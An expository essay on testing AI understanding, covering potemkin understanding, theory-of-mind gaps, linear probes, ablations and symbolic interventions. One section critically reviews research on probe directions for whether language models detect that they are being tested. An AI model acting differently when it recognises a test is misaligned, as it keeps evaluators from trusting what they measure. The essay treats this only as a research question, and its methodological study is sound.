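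Earlier exposure can also lower a score. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading language models on slightly altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. It reports that the models rarely adjusted their reasoning to the changes, and that some produced polished arguments that worked only for the original puzzle. The familiar wording is a spurious feature here, because it always appeared with one solution in the training data. A model that fails the altered puzzle might have solved it if it had never seen the original. The failure rates may be out of date, but a tester still can't assume that familiar material only makes a test easier.

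### Why a few questions are enough for people

Even if every test question were new to the model, a tester would still need a reason to infer understanding from a few correct answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why this inference works for people and when it works for models.

Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function that marks each string in *X* as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *g*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have, which includes *g* and all the human misunderstandings. A keystone set is a smallest set of strings *S* such that

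if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*.

Among people, only someone who understands the concept gets every question in the keystone set right. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. This person's haikus will all be wrong in the same way. A simplified version of the argument, with three strings, shows how it works.

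| | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Human misunderstanding | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Possible model misunderstanding | Valid | Valid | Valid |

If people only ever have the interpretations in the first two rows, a single question about the definition distinguishes them, so that question is a keystone set. A model with the interpretation in the third row also answers it correctly, but accepts the wrong poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

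Three strings have 2³ = 8 possible interpretations. If a model could have any of them, the tester would have to ask about all three strings. An exam can be shorter only if most of the possible misunderstandings never occur.

Let *L* be the set of interpretations that language models can have. A keystone set for people is a valid test for models if *L* = *H*. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an exam would also work for a model whose misunderstandings were very unlike people's if each one led to at least one wrong answer. But examiners choose their questions to catch human mistakes, so they have no reason to expect the questions to catch a model's mistakes unless they have some reason to think that models make the same ones.

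An exam score still predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample. The problem is inferring from this that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

### Explaining a rhyme scheme and writing one

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used the definition as the keystone. If a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept in three ways:

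- classifying examples, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme
- generating an example that met certain conditions
- editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept

The researchers tried to use material that the models had not been trained on. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and the researchers wrote others themselves. Economics PhD students supplied the game theory examples.

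The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o explained clearly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote alternate lines that didn't rhyme.

The classification rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5 percent of the answers were wrong. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 1. The doubling is reasonable because, if a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, 27.5 percent wrong answers imply that it guessed on 55 percent of the questions. But they didn't rescale the rates for generating and editing, and the models gave fewer wrong answers when classifying than on either of those tasks.

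"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken interpretation of a concept. Each model was asked for an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. Someone who mistakenly believed that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would write such haikus and accept them, so their answers would be consistent. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases on average, from 1.5 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o.

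GPT-4o wrote lines that did not rhyme, but seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has conflicting ideas of the same concept. But the model may know what a rhyme is and still fail to produce one, just as a singer can know a tune and still hit a wrong note.

In a further test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and then grade the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. With the same rescaling undone, the models' grades conflicted with their answers in about 31 percent of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound, since a model may also accept its own wrong answers. However, it is a lower bound on mistakes, which can come from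 a slip in reasoning or a badly worded question as well as from a misunderstood concept.

The two checks also differ on which models are worst. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had the most self-contradictions on the first check but were among the best on the second. This would be odd if both checks measured how fragmented a model's concepts are.

### Do people pass this test?

The most obvious objection is that students memorise definitions too. Many people can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story about a bad relationship. For them, a definition is not a keystone, and they often give the combination of answers that is supposed to be impossible for humans.

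Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They use examples to argue that the models made mistakes nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the failed rhymes but less so for the psychological biases, where the examples were 40 posts from an online forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled these posts, but other experts might reasonably have disagreed with some labels. Without human scores, we don't know how much of the 27.5 percent is peculiar to models.

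Another objection is to Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that their findings undermine existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for models. Their keystone was a single definition, but serious exams mostly ask people to apply what they know. The team considered this and simulated longer keystone sets that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions. But the standard for those ten questions was high. If it required all ten answers to be right, a model that gets 90 percent of such questions right would meet it only 35 percent of the time.

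A model might also understand a concept but fail to apply it for some other reason, which is the difference between competence and performance described earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, the way a model splits text into fragments, and restrictions on its output among the things that can affect performance. Rhymes and syllables are especially hard because a model that reads fragments of written words has no direct access to how they sound. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, since people often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

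This objection is reasonable, but it needs independent support, such as evidence that the model succeeds when someone removes the supposed obstacle. Without that support, any failure could be attributed to performance, and a test could never show that the model lacks the concept.

### A gap that reminders partly close

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) looked for this kind of evidence. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. The paper separates explicit questions, about what someone believes, from applied ones, about what the person will do as a result and whether it would be reasonable. In a typical story, a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone off, with no outward sign of it. The explicit question is whether the shopper knows the milk has gone off, and an applied question is whether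 the shopper will buy it.

Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, answered 99.4 percent of the explicit questions correctly but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 percent, so the model was systematically wrong. Saxena and colleagues reviewed the errors and found that it tended to answer as though the shopper knew about the milk.

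They then tried several kinds of help.

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| A short round of extra training on an answered question | 37.1% |
| A reminder about the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| An answered question in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the extra training | 69.7% |

The reminder is the most informative of these. It more than doubled the model's accuracy while adding little that the model couldn't already work out, given its near-perfect score on the explicit questions. Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using what it could state. The answered questions are weaker evidence because, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, they may have supplied the missing knowledge.

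The recovery was only partial, since even 69.7 percent is not far above guessing. Some kinds of help also made results worse. Adding the answered question to the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on judging whether an action was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. On another test, of how people's mental states change over time, the researchers gave the models tables listing those states. The best of the three models still got only 42.2 percent right, so reminding the models of the facts was not enough on that test.

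Saxena and colleagues cite clinical research on people with the same gap, who identify others' beliefs correctly but fail to use them to predict behaviour. This counts against the claim that no human would answer this way, but it doesn't show that the gap is common among people or has the same cause.

All three models in this study were small, with 7 to 20 billion adjustable weights, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the gap. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Neither set of failure rates can be assumed to apply to the leading models of late 2026.

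### Do newer models know the definitions?

Some newer studies cover larger models, but they measure something slightly different. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to judge definitions from an international standard. Half of the definitions were correct, and the researchers had falsified the rest by deleting a phrase or replacing some words with related ones.

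They expected the models to recognise the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss the subtle changes. Instead, all five were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, and most looked for faults or even invented them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

A model may reject a correct definition even if it understands the term. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too, so an expert might well call this definition too narrow. Asking whether a definition is correct also invites criticism. The study shows that a model's verdict on a definition can depend on a general tendency to object, which makes such verdicts poor keystones. It does not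 show whether these models can apply the terms.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models' ideas are like people's. It repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, and found that models relied much more on verbal associations than people did. Even the largest models tested were far from human levels. This is only indirect evidence against assuming that *L* = *H*, because a model can have unusual associations with "justice" and still apply the word correctly.

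### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers an explanation for any unhuman gaps that models have, and it applies to neural networks in general. On his account, a system understands a property of a target, such as the position of a planet, if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, has a stable connection to the target, and can be used to make reliable predictions. Storing the training examples in a table doesn't count, because the internal model has to be shorter than a full list of the data and capture patterns that would also hold in new data from the same source.

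Freeborn thinks that networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is typically fractured. A network has a patchwork of rules that each work for some inputs, rather than a few general principles. A small, unimportant change to an input can move it from one rule's area to another's and sharply change the network's behaviour. As a possible example, he cites research by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, rather than by memorising the sums or using a method that always works.

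Freeborn's clearest example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. He trained it on 60 percent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to almost 100 percent. By then, its answers depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as they should.

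This example helps explain why keystones can fail. Before the change, a correct answer to one of the training pairs gave a tester almost no evidence about the other pairs. Afterwards, one general method produced all the answers, so success on some was good evidence of success on the rest. Freeborn describes the difference with a distinction from the philosophy of science, between a theory whose parts support one another and a "monstrous" one that strings separate claims together. A short exam works only if the parts of the examinee's knowledge support one another. If a model's ability to define a haiku and its ability to write one come from separate patches, testing one reveals little about the other.

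According to Freeborn, patchworks are common because a flexible network can fit its data with them, and because training improves the network in small steps, which tend to find local rules first. Once the error is low, there is usually little pressure to replace these rules with more general ones. A penalty on large weights put such pressure on the network that learned addition, and its task had a simple rule to find. On this view, how fractured a network's understanding is depends on its training, which is what the tester of a large pretrained model knows least about.

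The account has limits as an explanation of the language model results. Freeborn's worked examples are networks trained on narrow, well-defined problems, and he leaves language models for later work. He also claims only that understanding is often fractured, so the hypothesis is hard to refute without a measure of how fractured a particular system is.

He doesn't think people are so different either. Much of what they know about walking, catching a ball or playing chess is also piecemeal, and they couldn't derive it from general principles. If the same is true of concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy, then the set *H* is larger and messier than the keystone argument assumes, and a short exam may test people's understanding less reliably than examiners think.

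## Do tests of internal representations avoid these assumptions?

If a model's weights are public, researchers can inspect its activations even when they can't find out what text it was pretrained on. But to identify a concept in those activations, they first have to train a probe or some other tool on examples they have collected. Those examples can contain spurious correlations or too little variety, just as the network's own training data can.

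### How to fit a linear probe

A linear probe for "horse" consists of a list of weights *v* and a number *b*. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fit these to an image classifier's activations *z* at one layer, so that

*v* · *z* + *b* > 0 for pictures with a horse, and *v* · *z* + *b* < 0 for the others.

Logistic regression turns this sum into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v* · *z* + *b*))), and adjusts *v* and *b* to make *p* high for the horse pictures and low for the rest. Researchers then treat *v* as the network's direction for "horse".

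With 50 pictures of each kind, the probes fitted their training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts tried. This means very little, because each picture produces far more activations than there are pictures, and a weighted sum can then separate almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Many different directions fit equally well, and which one the probe uses depends on the fitting algorithm. Only the accuracy on new pictures is informative, and it averaged 81 percent, where guessing would give 50. So the activations contain something correlated with horses in this collection of photographs, which could be horses, pasture or both.

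A linear probe may recover a property from a network that has not learned it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a wide network with random weights mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of them. In their simulation, every input depended on two hidden numbers, and a probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

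They also suggest running the prediction backwards, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers explain. At a width of 1,024 units, the share was about 20 percent for untrained networks and 78 percent for trained ones, or 99 percent if training had penalised large weights. The ordinary probe did about equally well on all of them. A low share doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since a network may encode it along a curve or use most of its activity for other things. But these results do show why probing an untrained copy is a useful comparison, which the original unit tests lacked.

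### Could the probe have learned anything?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they invented a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Cat", for example, might always be labelled a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise the label for each word.

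The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes identify parts of speech with almost equal accuracy. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy could come largely from memorising each word's usual label. Even the linear probe learned a surprising number of random labels.

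Ranking a network's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

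*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label. The paper says the ideal learner for that task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't measure how well a probe could learn a rule that depends on context. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

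A more serious limitation for concept tests is that control tasks detect probes that memorise, but not probes that learn the wrong feature. A linear probe trained on the farm photographs could fit random labels very poorly, and therefore be highly selective, while detecting only grass. Barez and colleagues give an example from language, in which a probe for parts of speech works by detecting how common a word is.

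### Horse detectors that never saw a horse

To find out how much one can infer about a probe's concept from its accuracy, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built bad probes. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", then ran it on further pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 pictures from other pictures without horses. None of the second probe's training pictures contained a horse, but when tested on the real concepts, such probes averaged 74 percent accuracy, against 81 percent for the ordinary ones.

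The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

This experiment doesn't quite show that they are right, though they may be. The 50 pictures were selected using the first probe, so they all score highly along its direction, and a second probe trained to pick them out will tend to point the same way whatever the first one detects. If the first probe responded only to the animal's shape, its mistakes would be pictures of donkeys and cows, and a second probe trained on those pictures would probably do quite well on horses without using the background.

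A more direct check was to replace the background of each test picture with a random one. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83 percent to 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63 to 59 percent. The ordinary probes must therefore have relied heavily on backgrounds. That reliance may not explain the whole drop, though, because no probe in the comparison did better than 61 percent on these pictures. Some of the objects filled as little as 1 percent of the image, and the network itself may have been worse at recognising them in odd surroundings.

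The probes had still learned something about their concepts. Pushing the network's activations in the "dog" direction made individual dog breeds more probable about 70 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for most unrelated classes.

A probe also has its own inductive bias, which researchers choose when they decide how to fit it, often without thinking of it as a choice. One popular method takes the average activations for pictures with the concept and subtracts the average for pictures without it. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the horse average includes the grass almost as strongly as if all 100 did. Logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit the one horse on a beach. Accordingly, increasing the training set from 10 to 250 pictures of each kind made the logistic probes more accurate, but not the ones based on averages.

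### How much correlation can a probe tolerate?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between concepts in the probes' training data without changing the network. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They controlled how closely two of the concepts were correlated by repeating certain sentences, such as positive ones about science. They then measured how closely each probe's output followed the concept it was meant to detect.

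The probes performed steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. If two properties are each present half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree (both present or both absent) in 75 percent of the examples. Under the same assumption, if the presence of cows and the presence of grass agree in 99 percent of photographs, their correlation is 0.98, far into the range where the probes got worse.

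The main alternative to probes was the sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to represent a network's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. Probes outperformed the autoencoders up to a correlation of about 0.9. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was less accurate than the probes at low correlations but didn't get worse as the correlation rose. Mueller and colleagues take the optimistic view that, with the best method, spurious correlations matter only when they are nearly complete. That is encouraging for a dataset with four known concepts, but someone probing for "cow" doesn't have a list of everything that might be correlated with cows.

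They also found that even when features looked separate, changing the one most closely tied to a concept often changed other concepts in the model's output. A tester who finds a probe or feature that responds to only one concept may therefore still be unable to alter that concept alone.

### The same question in 36 wordings

Probes can also suffer from too little variety in their training data. In the unit tests, probes trained on a single slice did worse on unfamiliar classes. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an example of this in current research on whether language models can tell when they are being tested. Researchers usually collect activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, subtract one average from the other, and treat the result as the model's direction for "being tested".

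Noël wrote six wordings for the test prompts and six for the ordinary ones, and put the same task text inside each. Pairing these wordings gave 36 directions per model. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs averaged 0.37. The 0.9995 shows only that the wording has a consistent effect, though someone who had tried only one pair would take it as a sign of excellent reliability.

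Published studies have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two of them reached opposite answers. Noël could reproduce either answer with four models from one family. Changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. The reliability of a comparison between the models, where 1 is perfect, would be only 0.02 with unlimited test questions and one pair of wordings, but 0.54 with unlimited wordings. Similarly, in Moisio and colleagues' experiment on COGS, adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference, but adding new constructions made a large one.

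The data for scoring these probes also contain a spurious feature. The "test" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "ordinary use" examples are real requests from users, so a probe can classify most of them by format alone. Noël found that a direction with no information about testing could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores. These scores are therefore poor evidence about whether models can recognise a test.

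### Removing a concept step by step

If a probe can't show that a network uses a concept, a natural next step is to remove the concept and see what changes. The unit tests did this with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the directions the classifier uses from the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one direction, perpendicular to all those removed before. Ravfogel and colleagues show that each projection moves the activations as little as possible while completely disabling that round's classifier.

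For an example of what can go wrong, suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image. An oval adds (1, 1) to them, and a rectangle subtracts (1, 1). A smooth edge adds (0, 2), and a fuzzy edge subtracts (0, 2).

| Image | Activations | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth oval | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Fuzzy oval | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Smooth rectangle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
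| Fuzzy rectangle | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The classifier that separates ovals from rectangles by the widest margin uses only the first number, so round one sets that number to zero. The second number can still partly predict shape, since calling everything above −2 an oval gets three of the four images right. Round two therefore removes the second number too, which also removes the information about edge style. Lovering and Pavlick found the same pattern, where one round removed too little and several rounds damaged every concept.

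In this example, a single projection would have been enough if it had removed a better direction. The average oval is at (1, 1) and the average rectangle is at (−1, −1). Removing the direction between these averages moves both smooth images to (−1, 1) and both fuzzy images to (1, −1), which removes all information about shape but leaves edge style perfectly readable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes this kind of projection. But averages are sensitive to outliers, so this method can also remove the wrong direction.

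### What a failed ablation leaves open

If the network has a name for each of the four images and still names an image of the right shape after round one, it may be using the second number. That number's values, −3, −1, 1 and 3, are enough for a linear classifier with four names to identify every image, whereas a linear classifier trained only on shape could use them to get at most three out of four right. Making `predict` linear, as Lovering and Pavlick did, therefore doesn't stop it from using information that the ablation left behind, because a linear classifier with many names can make finer distinctions than one with two.

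More generally, if a network's names still match the shape better than chance after an ablation, some information about shape must have survived, since anyone could recover it by looking up which shape each name stands for. Such a failed causal test therefore always means that the removal was incomplete. The form of the surviving information remains unclear. It could be a second copy of "oval", which the network uses as Fodor requires, or a single symbol for "smooth oval" that has no "oval" inside it.

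The examples used for the ablation also affect what it removes. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. Similarly, an ablation could remove layout on average across all 18 classes but leave it readable among smooth ovals, where a network needs it to tell a "dax" from a "slup".

A network sometimes seems to ignore information that a probe can read. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for toxic language and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the score cut its average from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and barely affected the score.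 Across the four concepts studied, removing features of this second kind changed the next word in 92 to 100 percent of cases.

The contrast is partly built in, because Palit and colleagues selected the first group of features for not contributing to the next word. Removing features that contributed to both the probe's score and the next word lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next word in 38 percent of cases. For truthfulness, the next word changed in 67 percent of cases. The model therefore uses some of what the probes detect. It may also use more of it later in the text, since recognising an insult need not affect the very next word.

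### Replacing a symbol instead of erasing it

The clearest causal results so far come from a different kind of intervention. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a network's states might be built from symbols attached to roles. In "cats chase dogs", the symbols are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each symbol has a list of numbers *f*, and each role has a list *r*. Multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r* gives a table, written *f* ⊗ *r*, that stands for the symbol in that role. The whole state is then approximately

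*E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where the sum adds up the tables, *W* rearranges the result into a list of the right length, and *b* shifts it. "Dogs chase cats" gets a different state because "dogs" is now combined with the role of subject. The unit tests didn't cover structure of this kind.

The researchers choose the roles, fit the other parts of the formula to the network's own states, and replace those states with the formula's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what the network needs. They first tried this on ten small networks that reversed lists of letters. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends, the networks were right at least 99.98 percent of the time. When all letters had the same role, they did very badly. A scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse than the successful scheme, which had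 21, so the good fit doesn't come simply from having many numbers to adjust.

They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced the model's states for the task input at every layer, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

An edit to a state subtracts one symbol-role pair and adds another. In one task, the model had to put sentences into the present tense. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

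| Edit in GPT-OSS | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average over 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

These figures are very different from the result of the failed causal test of 2022. One likely reason is that ablation leaves an empty slot, which never occurs in ordinary use, whereas replacing a symbol produces a state much like one the network would have for another sentence. The researchers also changed every state in which their formula placed the symbol. When they changed only the states for the word itself, edits to its role were much less effective. So an intervention in one place can fail even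 when the network uses the structure.

However, a successful edit does not rule out that the network has a single, indivisible symbol for "polite describing the subject". If the formula describes both sentences accurately, the edit moves the network from its state for one to its state for the other, so the answer should change even if the network has such a symbol.

### Combinations the formula has not seen

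To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations of letter and position, such as C in third place, when they fitted the formula. The formula could then work out the state for a list with C in third place only by combining a value for C fitted from other positions with a value for third place fitted from other letters. If the network had an unrelated symbol for every pair of letter and position, this would be impossible. With *n* unfamiliar pairs, the best option would be to guess the order of the remaining letters, which would be right with probability 1/*n*!, or one in six for three letters.

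The formula did far better than this except with a Transformer trained to interleave letters from the two ends of a list, and with GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic. For nearly all the other networks and tasks, the results are good evidence that the states are built from reusable parts, which is close to what `is_token_of_type` was meant to test.

The networks themselves had no such gaps in their training, so the experiment doesn't show that they can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues note this and suggest that networks may build orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in their training. That would explain how a network could have reusable internal parts and still fail on "hedgehog" as an object. Examining a trained network's internal representations therefore doesn't remove the effect of its training data.

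The formula also doesn't establish which symbols a network uses, because the researchers propose the roles, and a rich set of roles can imitate a simpler one. They also don't think the networks are exactly symbolic. In another experiment, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. It succeeded 71 percent of the time with the model's real states and 96 percent with the formula's version of them. They take this to mean that the model follows the symbolic pattern imperfectly and that the formula removes the imperfections.

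### What about the image models?

McCoy and colleagues tested networks that process letters, words and code, so their results don't refute the 2022 conclusion about image encoders. A comparable experiment would subtract "oval" from the state for a dax, add "rectangle", and check whether the network now outputs "blick". It would also need to withhold some of the 18 classes when fitting the formula. Otherwise, the edit could succeed even if the encoder had a separate symbol for each class.

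There is some reason to think it might work. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study image encoders whose outputs let linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts work on all of them. They prove that, under certain idealised conditions, such an output must be a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, and that changing one concept must move the output at right angles to changes in the others. They found this structure to a limited extent in several image models, including CLIP, the source of two of the encoders in the unit tests. Models with more of this structure did better on new combinations.

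In the example with two numbers, the first round of ablation left some of the shape behind because the shape and edge directions are not at right angles. If they had been, one round would have removed shape completely without changing edge style. Uselis and colleagues found that concept directions are only nearly at right angles and that representations are only approximately the sum of their parts, so incomplete removal is a plausible explanation for the 2022 failure. But an orderly arrangement of concepts in CLIP's output doesn't show that a classifier uses "oval" when it calls something a dax.

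## How can a test be made less dependent on these assumptions?

A tester who controls the training can vary the strength of a correlation and the amount and variety of data, then see whether the test's conclusion changes. For example, if the upper object in an image model's training pictures is usually red, the tester can vary how often it is red and check whether the model learns "above" each time.

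### Five rules that fit

Each picture is 64 pixels high and shows two different shapes at random positions. One shape is red and the other blue, and one of them has a white outline. The network has to answer yes if the outlined shape is above the other, which here means its centre is higher. Since the answer doesn't involve the names of the shapes, the tester can later use shapes the network has never seen.

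Before training, the tester lists the rules that would do well on the training pictures and works out the answers each would produce in the test. Using colour is an obvious alternative to using position. A network could also answer yes whenever the outlined shape is in the top half of the picture. This unintended shortcut gives the right answer 75 percent of the time when positions are random. The network could also combine colour and position.

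| Outlined shape in the test picture | Rule: above | Rule: red | Rule: in top half | Rule: above and red | Rule: above or red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and red, both shapes in bottom half | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above and blue, both in bottom half | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Below and red, both in top half | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Below and blue, both in top half | No | No | Yes | No | No |
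| Score, with equal numbers of each | 100% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

Exchanging the two colours turns a picture of the first kind into one of the second, and a picture of the third kind into one of the fourth, so the test consists of minimal pairs. Each of the five rules gives a different pattern of answers. The total score is less informative because two different mistakes both score 75 percent, so the tester should report the score for each kind of picture separately.

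### 360 training runs

The upper shape is red in 50, 90, 99 or 100 percent of the training pictures, depending on the condition. At 50 percent, colour carries no information about position. The tester combines each of these levels with three sizes of training set and three levels of variety (2, 8 or 32 different shapes), which makes 36 conditions. The tester trains ten copies of the network in each condition, for a total of 360 training runs.

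The pictures in which the upper shape is blue are the counterexamples to the colour rule, and the grid contains very different numbers of them:

| Upper shape is red | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the conditions have 1,000 counterexamples each, but these make up 10 percent of the 10,000 pictures in the first and 1 percent of the 100,000 pictures in the second. The lookup table that defines a fair training set needs only enough counterexamples to fill its gaps, whereas the naive Bayes learner is affected by their share of the data. If networks do better in the first condition, the share must matter, since the second has just as many counterexamples and more data overall.

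The number of pictures and the variety of shapes also interact. With 32 shapes, there are 992 ways to choose an outlined shape and a different partner, so each combination appears about once in 1,000 pictures. With two shapes, there are only two combinations, so each appears about 500 times.

Each copy should have its own starting weights and its own random sample of pictures, because a set of ten counterexamples could easily be unusual. All the networks should train for the same number of steps, since otherwise those with larger training sets would also train for longer. Saving checkpoints during training takes few extra resources and would matter in a case like the one in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). That paper found that different parts of a model's grasp of a map emerged at different stages of training, and that behavioural scores alone could not show which parts were present.

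If each run takes ten minutes on one GPU, the whole grid takes 60 hours. Repeating the grid with pretrained and random encoders, each either frozen or trained, would fill the gaps in the original comparison of pretrained and untrained networks. These four combinations would take 1,440 runs and up to 240 hours in total, which is manageable for small images.

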